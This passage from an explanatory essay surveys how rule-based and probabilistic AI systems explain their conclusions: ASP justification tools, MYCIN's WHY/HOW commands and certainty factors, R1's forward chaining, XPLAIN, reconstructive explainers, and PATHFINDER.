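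Because s(CASP) builds the tree while answering the question, the tree also reflects how it reached the answer. This approach can also save work. In another of Arias and colleagues' examples, Bob either goes to the opera or stays home each day, and always stays home on Mondays. s(CASP) answers the query "When does Bob go to the opera?" with one model covering any day except Monday. An equivalent clingo program lists 64 models, because Bob could do either on each of the other six days.

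The difference was larger for a heart failure advice program based on nearly 80 pages of medical rules. Arias and colleagues asked why it had chosen a drug called an ACE inhibitor. s(CASP) took 0.35 seconds, while an earlier version of xclingo took 1 minute 53 seconds because it went through 1,024 answer sets that differed in treatments unrelated to the question. The s(CASP) explanation also included the lack of evidence that the patient was pregnant or had a history of angioedema, a type of swelling. xclingo's explanation left this out, and a doctor who knew that the patient was pregnant would need it to spot the error.

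These comparisons favour s(CASP) because each covers one statement rather than a complete solution, such as a full timetable. Its concise output also depends on omitting statements irrelevant to the question. Arias and colleagues warn that justifying those statements can make the number of justifications grow exponentially with the size of the program. According to Eiter and colleagues, s(CASP) also lacks several features that the other tools support, such as counting in xASP2.

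### Choices, contrasts and contradictions

None of these tools can explain why the donkey is sold instead of becoming a musician. s(CASP)'s explanation is that d is sold because there is no evidence that d is a musician, and that there is no such evidence because d is assumed to be sold. This is circular, but it accurately reflects the program, which contains no reason to prefer either outcome. Some programs have explicit choice rules that direct the solver to pick, and Eiter and colleagues say that the choice itself is then the best justification available. A complete account would add that the rules allowed another answer and the solver happened to return this one. An owner who saw only the derivation of "sold" might think that the rules required the sale.

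Sometimes the program does contain a reason, but an ordinary derivation leaves it out. Suppose the manager adds a rule that no donkey over 21 may be a musician. Now "sold" is the only answer. Asked why d is sold, a tool could still cite d's age being over 10, but someone who asks why d is sold *and not a musician* needs to know about the new rule. Eiter and colleagues describe a method for answering such contrastive questions by searching for a similar program in which the other outcome occurs. Here it would remove the age limit for musicians, so the limit becomes part of the explanation. In their survey, they name no tool that implements the method, and they find no existing way to explain why a program has so many answer sets, or so few.

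If we add that d can sing and that every donkey that can sing must be a musician, the program has no answer set, because d is 25. A debugging tool can look for a smallest group of rules that cannot hold together, so that removing any one of them restores an answer. The conflict here is easy to understand, but in larger problems the useful explanation may be a fact that appears nowhere in the rules. For example, a network may be impossible to colour with three colours because four of its nodes are all neighbours of one another. Eiter and colleagues think that pointing out those four nodes would satisfy a knowledgeable user, but say nobody knows how to derive such explanations.

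Solvers can instead produce a proof that no answer exists, for another program to check. Developers adapted this technique from SAT solvers, which determine whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The proofs can be enormous. In 2016, three computer scientists used a SAT solver on the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which is to determine whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. ScienceAlert reports that this is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The team reduced more than 10²³⁰⁰ possible colourings to about a trillion cases, which 800 processors checked in two days.

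A short program can check the positive half of the result by testing every triple in a given colouring of the numbers up to 7,824. The negative half needed a proof of almost 200 terabytes. The team verified it and, according to *Computer generated math proof is largest ever at 200 terabytes* (2016), published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can rebuild it. Engadget's *Largest-ever math proof chews up 200TB of data* (2016) puts the processing time for the compressed version at about 30,000 hours, and CNRS News' *The Longest Proof in the History of Mathematics* (2016) estimates that a person would need 10 billion years to read the full proof. Provided the formula states the problem correctly, running the check gives excellent grounds for believing that no such colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,825, but it doesn't explain what is special about that number.

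## How do rule-based expert systems answer "why" and "how"?

Stanford's infection program MYCIN had WHY and HOW commands several years before Sergot and colleagues ran the Nationality Act in APES. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the commands grew out of a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's developers, had added a command that displayed the code of the rule behind the current question. The team realised that doctors could use the same display if it were in English. Randy Davis, who joined the project later, turned it into WHY and added HOW.

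### Rules, facts and an interpreter

A production system such as MYCIN consists of production rules, a store of current facts (for MYCIN, facts about the patient) and an interpreter that picks the rules to try. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

MYCIN's interpreter uses backward chaining, starting from a rule for the whole consultation, whose first condition is that the patient has an organism that needs treatment. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* explains that MYCIN, unlike Prolog, tries every rule that bears on a goal, because each may add some evidence. It asks the doctor for laboratory results first and uses rules if the doctor doesn't know. It tries the rules first for matters of judgement, such as whether an organism is a contaminant.

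Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give Rule 009 as an example. In LISP, the programming language of MYCIN, it looks like this (with simpler labels):

```
IF    ($AND (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)
            (SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS))
THEN  (CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)
```

In English, the rule is that if the organism's gram stain is negative and its shape is round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. CNTXT stands for whichever organism MYCIN is considering, and 800 represents 0.8 because the scale runs to 1,000.

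MYCIN translates its rules into English automatically. The experts' rules use only about 60 building blocks, such as SAME and CONCLUDE, and each block has a phrase with blanks to fill in. For example, in the phrase "the (2) associated with (1) is known", MYCIN can put an organism's portal of entry in blank 1 and a list of likely pathogens in blank 2. The programmers therefore had to describe about 60 blocks instead of 500 rules, and a new rule that used the same blocks needed no extra description. MYCIN also words evidence according to the number attached to it, calling it "strongly suggestive" from 0.8 upwards, "suggestive" from 0.4 and "weakly suggestive" below that.

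The doctor therefore reads a translation of the same rule that the interpreter runs, but its wording can be ambiguous. For example, some rules depend on whether an earlier dose of a drug was "adequate", and a doctor may understand that word differently from the expert who wrote the rule.

### The history tree

While it runs, MYCIN builds a trace called the history tree. Each node is a goal, together with the question MYCIN put to the doctor or the rules it tried. For each rule, the node records whether it succeeded and, if it didn't, which condition failed. When a rule needs a fact that MYCIN doesn't have, finding that fact becomes a new goal further down the tree. Part of the tree for one consultation looks like this:

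```
Goal: identity of organism 1
    Question 7 to the doctor
    Rule 009: failed
    Rule 003: succeeded
    Goal: gram stain (needed by Rule 009)
        Question 11 to the doctor
    Goal: category (needed by Rule 003)
        Rule 037: succeeded
        Goal: caught in hospital? (needed by Rule 037)
            Question 15 to the doctor
```

Scott and colleagues' figure shows Rule 009 failing on its first condition, the gram stain. But in the accompanying dialogue, the organism is gram-negative, which satisfies that condition, and rod-shaped, which violates the other. This is probably a slip in the figure, and a reader can spot it only because the record includes the specific condition marked as failed.

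### WHY goes up and HOW goes down

MYCIN's question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN first displays its interpretation of this, then its goal, which is to determine the organism's category, and Rule 037, which connects the question to this goal.

The display shows which of the rule's conditions MYCIN has already established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). MYCIN still needs to establish whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. If not, the rule gives strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*, and weak evidence (0.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

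When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up one level and explains that Rule 003 uses the category to work out the organism's identity. For a sample from a sterile source, this rule compares the organism with the members of its category and assigns a certainty of 0.9 to each member that matches it in oxygen use and growth pattern.

HOW moves down the tree and, as in APES, takes a number that picks out a line of the display. A doctor can type HOW 1.3 to ask how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative. MYCIN answers that Rule 027 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. If the doctor types HOW 1.1 to ask about the gram stain, MYCIN answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question. A doctor who keeps asking HOW often reaches their own earlier answers and can check whether they typed them correctly.

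These explanations come from the record of the run, which gives them a good claim to be faithful. They do have some gaps:

- **The interpreter.** Scott and colleagues did not make the explanation routines read the interpreter's code. They wrote a separate routine for each type of question and built their own knowledge of the interpreter into it. If someone changed the interpreter but forgot a routine, MYCIN could describe a procedure that it no longer followed.

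- **The choice of drug.** Early versions chose among the possible drugs with ordinary LISP code instead of rules. The explanation system depended on rules, so it could not properly explain this last step, which produced the advice that the doctor would act on. William Clancey later worked on converting the code into rules for this reason.

- **The overall argument.** Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, describe MYCIN's answers as accurate about a portion of its reasoning, usually a single rule. Doctors could add a number to WHY to get several steps at once, but they seldom did.

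The rules also lack the medical reasons that make them sensible, a gap that Clancey criticised.

### Why MYCIN did not reach a conclusion

MYCIN keeps a list, for each attribute, of the rules that can draw conclusions about it. When a doctor asks why it did not reach a particular conclusion, MYCIN finds all the rules that could have produced that conclusion and reports why each one failed.

In one example, the doctor asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. Only Rule 033 could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and it requires a round organism. MYCIN had already determined that the organism wasn't round, so it never tried the rule. The doctor then asks why the organism isn't round, and MYCIN answers that the organism is definitely rod-shaped, which excludes every other shape.

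MYCIN's interpreter sometimes skips a rule because it would make the reasoning circular, rather than because of any fact about the patient. In this consultation, MYCIN needed an organism's category to find its identity, but Rule 112 uses the identity to find the category. If the doctor asks about Rule 112, MYCIN can display the whole circle of reasoning.

As with negation as failure, a "No" from MYCIN may mean only that no rule supported the conclusion. For streptococcus, the organism's shape is a good reason for the "No", but the doctor learns this only by asking for the reason.

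### What the numbers mean

The 0.8 in Rule 009 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (disproof) to 1 (proof). Positive numbers indicate evidence for a conclusion and negative numbers indicate evidence against it.

Facts have certainty factors too. Suppose a rule with a factor of 0.8 has three conditions, whose factors are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. MYCIN multiplies the lowest, 0.6, by the rule's 0.8, so the rule contributes 0.48. If any condition has a factor of 0.2 or less, MYCIN treats it as unknown and the rule fails.

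If two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors X and Y, the combined factor is:

X + Y(1 − X)

Combining 0.4 and 0.6 gives 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.76. The new evidence closes 60% of the gap between 0.4 and certainty. The result is the same whichever rule is applied first.

MYCIN displays these running totals when a doctor asks how it reached a conclusion. In Scott and colleagues' example, the factor for *E. coli* rises to 0.47 with one rule, 0.55 with the next and 0.74 with a third. The doctor had also entered *E. coli* as a guess, with a certainty of 0.3. MYCIN stores answers and inferences the same way, so the 0.74 includes the guess. By the formula, the rules alone would have given about 0.63. A doctor who took the 0.74 as an independent second opinion would be counting their own guess twice.

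The factor of 0.74 is not a 74% probability. In the same consultation, MYCIN gives *Bacteroides* 0.7, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* 0.4 and five other organisms smaller factors. An organism can have only one identity, so the probabilities of rival identities cannot add up to more than 1, but these factors add up to about 2.5. The output also contradicts Shortliffe's statement that the factors for rival identities cannot add up to more than 1.

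Heckerman (2013), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, emphasises that a certainty factor represents a change in belief, not a level of belief. Under the original definition, a positive factor is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. A factor of 0.5 would raise a probability from 10% to 55%, or from 60% to 80%. The doctor cannot work out the final probability without the starting one, which MYCIN does not supply.

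That definition also conflicts with the way MYCIN combines evidence. Heckerman starts with a probability of 40% and applies one piece of evidence worth 0.7 and another worth −0.5. Under the definition, the result is 41% if the favourable evidence comes first and 76% if it comes last. MYCIN's combined factor is the same in either order, so it cannot be following the definition. Heckerman shows that other probabilistic definitions work, but only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the conclusion is true, learning one piece does not change the probability of another. Two rules that respond to the same underlying symptom would break this condition and count the symptom twice.

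Even weak evidence adds up quickly. Ten rules supporting the same conclusion, each with a certainty factor of 0.2, would together give it a certainty factor of 0.89. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter on the history of the method, acknowledges this as a limitation, although it never became a serious problem for MYCIN.

The chapter also states that most of the factors mix probability with costs and benefits. *Pseudomonas* gets extra weight in patients with burns because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A factor can also reflect an expert's doubts about the rule. A doctor who sees a high number therefore can't tell whether an organism is likely or just dangerous to ignore. Combining these considerations may be reasonable in a program meant to recommend treatment, but it makes the number a poor measure of the evidence.

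The first version of the method also gave too much weight to conflicting evidence. Eight or nine rules could bring a conclusion to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of 0.8 would cut it to 0.199, just below the cut-off of 0.2, so MYCIN would treat the conclusion as unknown. The team changed the formula in about 1977, and the new version gives 0.99 in the same example.

The cut-off also caused a dispute within the team. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, gave some of them factors as low as 0.05 so that several weak clues could together pass 0.2. Clancey objected in a 1976 email that such a rule could not stand on its own, and that Yu might find some combinations of clues nonsensical if he saw them together. Yu replied that he had separated the clues because he believed they were independent. Clancey's objection applies to explanation as well as accuracy. If a conclusion depends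 on six weak clues, MYCIN can list the six rules, but none of them describes the combination of clues that an expert would have to judge.

The exact numbers seem to have mattered much less for treatment. In 1979, Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases with the rules' certainty factors rounded to coarser scales. Rounding to steps of 0.2 changed the list of organisms in three cases but didn't change any treatments. Allowing only the values 0, 0.5 and 1 changed the list in nine cases and the treatment in three. The chapter suggests that this is because one drug often works against many organisms.

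So a doctor can reasonably use the certainty factors to see which organisms MYCIN treats as serious candidates, but should not rely on small differences between them. The chapter expresses doubt that the highest factor would reliably identify the best diagnosis. Heckerman and Shortliffe's later paper, *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, argues that belief networks, a similar representation with a firm basis in probability theory, overcome many of these limitations.

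### When rules run forwards

Other expert systems use forward chaining, which starts from the facts instead of a goal. A well-known example is R1, also called XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure orders for its VAX computers. Given a customer's order, R1 adds any missing parts and works out where everything goes. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, describes a version with 772 rules, written in a language called OPS4, the predecessor of OPS5. It repeats three steps:

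1. **Match.** Find every rule whose conditions the current facts satisfy, along with the facts that satisfy them.
2. **Select.** Choose one of these matches. This step is also called conflict resolution.
3. **Act.** Carry out the chosen rule's actions, which usually change the facts and so change what matches next.

In OPS5, the cycle continues until a rule stops it or nothing matches, according to Gordon College's *OPS5 Reference*.

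MYCIN has little need for the selection step because it tries all the relevant rules and combines their evidence. In R1, several rules match on almost every cycle. McDermott notes that it often makes no difference which one fires, for example when two identical parts are available. But sometimes R1's design depends on the order. Each subtask has a rule that ends it, and that rule's only condition is that the subtask is the current one. For disk drives, the rule amounts to "if you are assigning disk drives, stop". If it fired first, R1 would move on with the disk drives unassigned. The subtask's other rules fire first because they have extra conditions, and OPS4 gives priority to a match that uses all the facts of another match and some more.

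OPS5 also favours rules that match the newest facts, as *Conflict Resolution*, from the University of Texas, explains. To see how this could affect an explanation, imagine a bank with two rules:

```
refuse   if there is no decision yet and income is under 1,200 euros
approve  if there is no decision yet and the applicant has been
         a customer for ten years
```

An applicant who has been a customer for twelve years and earns 900 euros a month matches both the rule that approves long-standing customers and the rule that refuses people earning under 1,200 euros. Once either rule fires, the other no longer matches. OPS5 would refuse the loan if a clerk entered the income last, and approve it if the clerk entered the customer history last. The explanation "Refused because income is under 1,200 euros" would be faithful, since that rule did fire, but it would leave out that the approval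 rule also matched and would have fired if the data had been entered in a different order.

Even someone with all the rules and facts may be unable to predict which rule a forward-chaining system will fire next. In the rule engine that LispWorks documents, a programmer can specify a series of tests, such as priority and then recency, to narrow down the matches. If several matches remain after every test, the manual does not specify which one fires. A complete trace therefore has to record, in order, the matches available on each cycle, the facts behind them, the tests that eliminated matches and the rule that fired.

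The trace should also include failed attempts. When R1 fits circuit boards into boxes, it first tries the best sequence if there seems to be enough space. If that fails, it tries a slightly worse sequence, and then any workable one. If nothing fits, it adds another box to the order. A customer who asks why they need the extra box should hear about the failed attempts, because the rule that added the box is only the last step.

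Such a trace would be long. McDermott reports that in a test on 50 orders in late 1979, R1 fired an average of 1,056 rules per order, for orders of about 90 components. Six experts spent one to two hours checking each finished configuration and found 12 errors in R1's knowledge. McDermott's team corrected the rules responsible, and R1 then configured all the orders correctly. The experts could judge the configurations without following the rule firings, but to correct R1, the team had to find the particular rules that had caused the mistakes.

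## What does a trace of fired rules leave out?

One of MYCIN's rules is not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under 8 years old. When the rule fires, the trace can show the rule and the child's age, but not why the age matters. Tetracycline settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. MYCIN has no record of this reason because it can apply the rule correctly without one.

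*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes how Clancey found this gap while building GUIDON, a program to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. MYCIN could already display its expert-supplied rules in answer to WHY and HOW. But these displays were of little use to students, who needed to know why each rule was correct and how a doctor would decide what to ask next.

### Support, structure and strategy

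Clancey divides the missing knowledge into three kinds, using a rule about steroids as the main example:

```
IF    the infection is meningitis
      and there is only circumstantial evidence about its cause
      and the meningitis is bacterial
      and the patient is receiving corticosteroids
THEN  the cause may be E. coli, Klebsiella pneumoniae
      or Pseudomonas aeruginosa
```

Support knowledge consists of the facts that make the rule reasonable. In this case, steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection.

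Structural knowledge is the system of categories that connects this rule to others. Taking steroids is one of several things that make a patient a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences, and the organisms in the rule are unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. The steroids rule is therefore one case of the general pattern that compromised hosts tend to get meningitis from unusual organisms. MYCIN's knowledge base contains the separate rules but not this pattern, and it doesn't even include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

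Strategy is the plan for what to consider and when. A doctor might ask about steroids to decide whether to look beyond the common causes, but MYCIN asks because it has reached a rule that mentions steroids.

Some of MYCIN's questions come in a sensible order because of how the experts arranged the conditions within a rule. The steroids rule, for example, checks for meningitis before checking whether it is bacterial. But the order of the rules themselves has no medical meaning. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, which is the order in which people entered them. The rule about alcoholism is number 535 and the one about steroids is number 543, so MYCIN tries the alcoholism rule first. A student who tried to learn a method of diagnosis from the sequence of questions would mistake the order in which the rules were entered for part of the method. The WHY command doesn't correct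 this mistake, because it shows how an answer will be useful but not why MYCIN asks the question at that point.

The trace also does not show that conditions in the same rule can serve different purposes. Rule 535 applies to patients who are over 17 and alcoholic. The age condition is there because the experts assumed that children are not alcoholics, so there was no point in asking. It is not evidence about meningitis, but someone reading the rule could easily conclude that being an adult increases the risk. Bench-Capon and colleagues' labels for conditions in logic programs address a similar problem.

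Clancey and a colleague reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a new system, NEOMYCIN, with an explicit classification of diseases and separate rules for strategy. One strategy rule is to pursue unusual causes if there are any. Because the strategy is written down, the system can explain it. The reorganisation took many hours of consultation with the original authors, who had to help work out what the rules and their conditions were for.

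### What the experts could not say

Clancey found that physicians very often cannot explain why the rules they believe and follow are correct, so asking experts for their reasons when they supply the rules would often fail. When physicians do offer reasons, they do so so slowly and tentatively that they can hardly be going through those steps consciously when they apply the rules. The steps from a child's age to blackened teeth, for example, are the same for every child, so a doctor doesn't need to repeat them.

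So even a perfect record of a doctor's thinking could leave out the support knowledge. It might contain only "young child, so no tetracycline". That would be a faithful process explanation, but the reasons to think the decision was right would have to come from elsewhere, such as a textbook.

These grounds matter most when a rule should not apply. If a child has a dangerous infection, a doctor who knows that the drug's main harm is to the teeth can decide to prescribe it anyway. Clancey also describes meningitis cases in the San Francisco Bay Area caused by *Coccidioides*, an organism that people normally encountered only by visiting the San Joaquin Valley. Freak winds had carried it to the Bay Area. The cases seemed to break all the rules, but an expert who understood how the infection spreads could make sense of them.

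Giving reasons has no natural stopping point. An explanation of the tetracycline rule can continue from teeth to bones, then to chemical bonding. Most people are satisfied once they hear about the teeth, because they already accept that a drug should not cause unwanted changes to the body. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) built a prototype that adapts its explanations to the user. According to Lacave and Diez, it rates the complexity and importance of each rule and concept, then selects what to show based on the user's experience and the level of detail requested.

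A satisfying reason can still be false. Medical students have long learned that bacteria "eat glucose", which helps them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Clancey notes that biological research has discredited this explanation, though it remains a useful memory aid. A tutor that gave it as the reason for the rule would be justifying good advice with a false explanation.

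### Text that can drift from the code

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, tackles the same problem in a program that advises on digitalis, a heart drug. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but an effective dose is close to a toxic one. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows used the program and asked questions aloud, which Swartout answered in person. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

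The program could not have given that answer, because it produced explanations by translating its own code into English. When asked how it dealt with high calcium, for example, it would report that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added high calcium to a list of reasons. The second step is bookkeeping, and the doctor learns from neither step why high calcium is a problem. An earlier paper, *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, compares this to a cook who can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

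The simplest solution is for a programmer to write the reason in English and attach it to the relevant code. Swartout warns that people can then change the text and the code independently, so the two may no longer match. Suppose a programmer attaches the sentence "Tetracycline blackens the teeth of children under 8" to MYCIN's rule, and a colleague later raises the age limit to 12 without changing the sentence. A doctor treating a ten-year-old would get a true statement that does not support the program's advice. The programmer must also anticipate every question, which Swartout considers nearly impossible for a large system.

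### A program that remembers why it was written

Swartout's own solution, XPLAIN, has the computer write the advice program and keep a record of its reasons for each part. It works as follows:

1. The developer supplies a *domain model*, which contains causal facts about the subject. Low potassium, high calcium, damage to the heart muscle and too much digitalis can each increase the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of parts other than its normal pacemaker to set the beat. This can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm.

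2. The developer also supplies general *domain principles*, which are methods with blanks in them. One is a method for anticipating a drug's toxicity. It looks for any finding that can cause the same dangerous change as too much of the drug. If the patient has that finding, the dose should be lower.

3. An automatic programmer, called the Writer, starts with the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it into smaller goals. One of these is to anticipate toxicity, so the Writer takes the principle above and searches the domain model for findings that fit. It finds low potassium, high calcium and heart muscle damage.

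4. The Writer fills in the blanks to produce specific instructions, such as "if calcium is high, reduce the dose of digitalis". It keeps breaking these down until it reaches basic operations such as multiplication.

5. It saves the tree of goals, together with the principles and facts that led to each piece of code. Swartout calls this tree the refinement structure.

The Writer must also handle patients who have both low potassium and high calcium. It checks in the domain model that neither condition causes the other and that their effects are additive. If so, the program makes both reductions, one after the other. Each reduction multiplies the dose by a positive number below 1, so the dose cannot become negative. In one example, the program reduces a dose of 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 because of high calcium.

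When the finished program prompts the doctor for a patient's potassium level, the doctor can type "why". XPLAIN replies that the program is anticipating digitalis toxicity. It explains that low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, so the program lowers the dose if potassium is low. If the doctor then types "why" when prompted for calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that points out the similarity to potassium. XPLAIN leaves out bookkeeping steps, which the developer can mark as being of interest only to programmers.

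While it deals with a patient, the advice program compares the calcium level with a threshold and multiplies, without reasoning about automaticity. It contains that comparison because of the causal facts. If the developer deleted the link between calcium and automaticity and ran the Writer again, both the calcium check and its explanation would disappear. XPLAIN's account therefore accurately describes how the program was written, as long as nobody edits the finished code by hand. It also gives the doctor medical grounds for the advice, which a trace of the multiplication would leave out.

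Stating the reasons exposed a mistake in the original program. It treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as increasing patients' sensitivity to digitalis, and multiplied the dose by 0.67. When Swartout tried to rebuild the step, myxedema did not meet the requirement that its effects add to those of the other findings. The medical literature showed that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body, and myxedema therefore belonged in a different part of the calculation. The old program's trace had shown the mistaken step accurately, but nothing in the trace indicated that the step was wrong.

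XPLAIN still cannot explain how the Writer decided that two effects add up, which is partly a medical question. In the calcium example, it states the multiplier of 0.8 but not why 0.8 was chosen over 0.7. A doctor who doubts one of the causal facts has to look elsewhere for the evidence. Swartout rebuilt major portions of the digitalis program, but not all of it. He compared the new explanations with the old ones but did not test them in a trial with doctors.

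### A better story than the trace

XPLAIN records its reasons before the program is used on any patient. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, propose constructing the explanation after the system has reached its answer, using a second problem-solving process solely for that purpose. They argue that most explanations are little more than a trace of detailed steps, which suits the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it.

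Their prototype, REX, starts with clues about the expert system's reasoning. As Lacave and Diez describe it, a filter selects which clues to pass on, another component uses a separate body of explanatory knowledge to connect them, and a third puts the result into English. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, calls the result a "line of explanation", distinct from the system's line of reasoning.

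Wick would even let the explainer substitute another method if the real one is too complicated for the user. Swartout had suggested the milder approach of telling users "white lies" and then correcting them. For example, an older version of the digitalis program cut the dose by a fixed amount when potassium was below a threshold, while a later version reduced the dose gradually as potassium fell. The older method is easier to understand, so an explanation could begin with it and then describe the real one. With Wick's substitution, the user might never hear about the real method.

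A reconstruction can therefore be clearer than the trace, but it no longer records how the system reached its answer. Suppose a typing error changes the age limit in the tetracycline rule from 8 to 80, and the program refuses the drug to a 40-year-old man who is allergic to it. The trace would show that he was refused because he is under 80, and anyone who read it would spot the error. A reconstructive explainer is designed to give a good medical reason, so it might cite his allergy instead. His doctor would then have a sound reason to accept the advice but no sign of the error, and the program would keep refusing tetracycline to other patients under 80.

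### Is a reconstruction still a justification?

Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, ask whether this kind of explanation deceives the user. Their tool, RIETO, explains plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe without using the planner's trace. In one example, the user asks why a cut uses an insert (the tip that does the cutting) of size 15. RIETO finds the rules about insert size, keeps those that apply to the job and agree with the plan, and selects the most specific. It answers that a square insert of size 15 is right for cuts with a medium chip section, a rule the planner may or may not have used. The user can then ask for the rule's source, a basic textbook on lathing.

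Kühn and Birk accept that developers need the real trace to check that the system uses its knowledge correctly. But they argue that users mainly want to know whether the plan is good, and that the best arguments for or against it may be ones the planner never considered. The planner has to ignore some relevant knowledge to find any plan, while RIETO can apply all of it to a single choice. They conclude that RIETO's judgement is likely to be better than the planner's. Their conclusion is reasonable, but they do not test it. RIETO also draws on the same knowledge base as the planner, so a false rule could cause errors in both.

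Their argument works only if the explainer can report that it cannot justify the plan. The bank's imagined loan program always prints a respectable reason for refusal, so the applicant cannot use its message to judge whether the refusal was right. RIETO looks first for rules that agree with the plan, but if it finds none, it reports that it cannot justify the choice and lists the rules that recommend something else. The user can also propose an alternative, such as a higher cutting speed, and see the arguments on both sides. A favourable answer from RIETO is therefore some evidence that the choice is sound, and the textbook reference lets the user check the rule behind it.

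So a reconstruction can be a justification if its premises are true and apply to the case, and if the explainer would have reported a problem had it found one. The user also has to know that it is a reconstruction, and the same is true of the reasons a language model gives after answering. A machinist who mistook RIETO's answer for the planner's own reasoning might stop checking the planner's choices, expecting it to choose size 15 for every cut with a medium chip section.

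## Which pattern recognisers can give the reasons for their verdicts?

A pattern recogniser learns its numbers from examples, so there is no expert or textbook to consult about each one. But in some recognisers the calculation is simple enough for a person to follow, so it can serve as the process explanation.

The naive Bayes classifier is one of these. Suppose that 10% of the patients at a clinic have a certain disease, so the odds before any examination are 1 to 9. A swollen gland is six times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it, which gives this finding a likelihood ratio of 6. A normal blood count is half as common in patients with the disease, so its ratio is 0.5. For a patient with both findings, the classifier multiplies:

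1/9 × 6 × 0.5 = 1/3

Odds of 1 to 3 equal a probability of 25%. The explanation for this verdict is the starting odds and the two ratios. A doctor can use them to redo the calculation, which was not possible with MYCIN's certainty factors.

Ratios explain a verdict better than changes in percentage because they don't depend on the order of the findings. If the classifier processes the gland first, the probability rises from 10% to 40%. If it processes the blood count first, the gland raises the probability from about 5% to 25%. In both cases the gland multiplies the odds by 6. Many programs add logarithms instead of multiplying, which here gives −2.20 + 1.79 − 0.69 = −1.10. The total is the log odds, and the logarithm of each ratio is that finding's weight of evidence.

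The method is "naive" because it assumes that the findings are conditionally independent, the same condition that Heckerman attached to certainty factors. If the clinic's records list the swollen gland twice under different names, the odds become 1/9 × 6 × 6 = 4, or a probability of 80%, when counting the gland once would give only 40%. The classifier's account would faithfully list both entries, but only a reader who knew that they described the same gland would spot the mistake.

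### PATHFINDER and the pathologists

Doctors did not always accept numbers of this kind as an explanation. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, reviewed programs that compare a patient's findings with numerical profiles of diseases. They judged that these programs could not explain to a physician how they reached their conclusions, and preferred programs that reason about causes.

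PATHFINDER advises pathologists on lymph-node disease, and its developers tried to make its probabilistic advice explainable. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes a version that covers more than 60 diseases and 130 features. It uses over 14,000 probabilities, most of which an expert estimated because measuring them would have taken too long. PATHFINDER therefore did not learn from examples as a typical pattern recogniser does, but its verdicts are hard to explain for the same reason, because they rest on many small pieces of evidence.

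In a sample consultation, the pathologist reports that the follicles, which are round clusters of immune cells, fill more than 90% of the tissue section, lie back to back and show prominent polarity. PATHFINDER lists the possible diseases with their probabilities and recommends looking for monocytoid cells next. To justify this recommendation, it displays a bar for each possible observation, showing how that observation would shift the balance between the two leading diagnoses, early AIDS and a benign overgrowth of follicles. If the cells are absent, the balance moves slightly towards the benign diagnosis. If they are present or prominent, it moves a long way towards AIDS. The display also shows that the check costs almost nothing. The pathologist reports that the cells are prominent, and early AIDS is the only diagnosis left.

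When MYCIN asked a question, its WHY command displayed the rule that needed the answer. PATHFINDER's bars show how much each possible answer would matter, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to do the check. But the bars cover only the two leading diseases, and they justify the next observation rather than the final diagnosis.

Even so, *Update on the Pathfinder Project* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1989) reports that users found some of the program's behaviour confusing or counterintuitive. Early versions worked only with the finest distinctions between diseases. The PATHFINDER team added broader categories closer to those that people use, and *The Use of a Heuristic Problem-Solving Hierarchy to Facilitate the Explanation* (Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues) presents this as a way to keep a complex reasoning strategy explainable. Wick would have left the reasoning alone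 and composed a clearer story about it, whereas the team simplified the reasoning itself so that the explanation could be clearer and still be faithful.

The later version of Pathfinder also dropped the assumption that findings are independent. In certain diseases, abundant follicles make it much more likely that the channels between them, called sinuses, are damaged, so the two findings should not count as separate evidence. The later version used a belief network, a diagram with arrows between features that depend on one another. According to *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (2016), this more complex version was at least as accurate as the expert who had supplied its knowledge. Its account of a diagnosis is harder to read, however, because the weight given to damaged sinuses now depends on what else the pathologist has seen.

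### Points and curves

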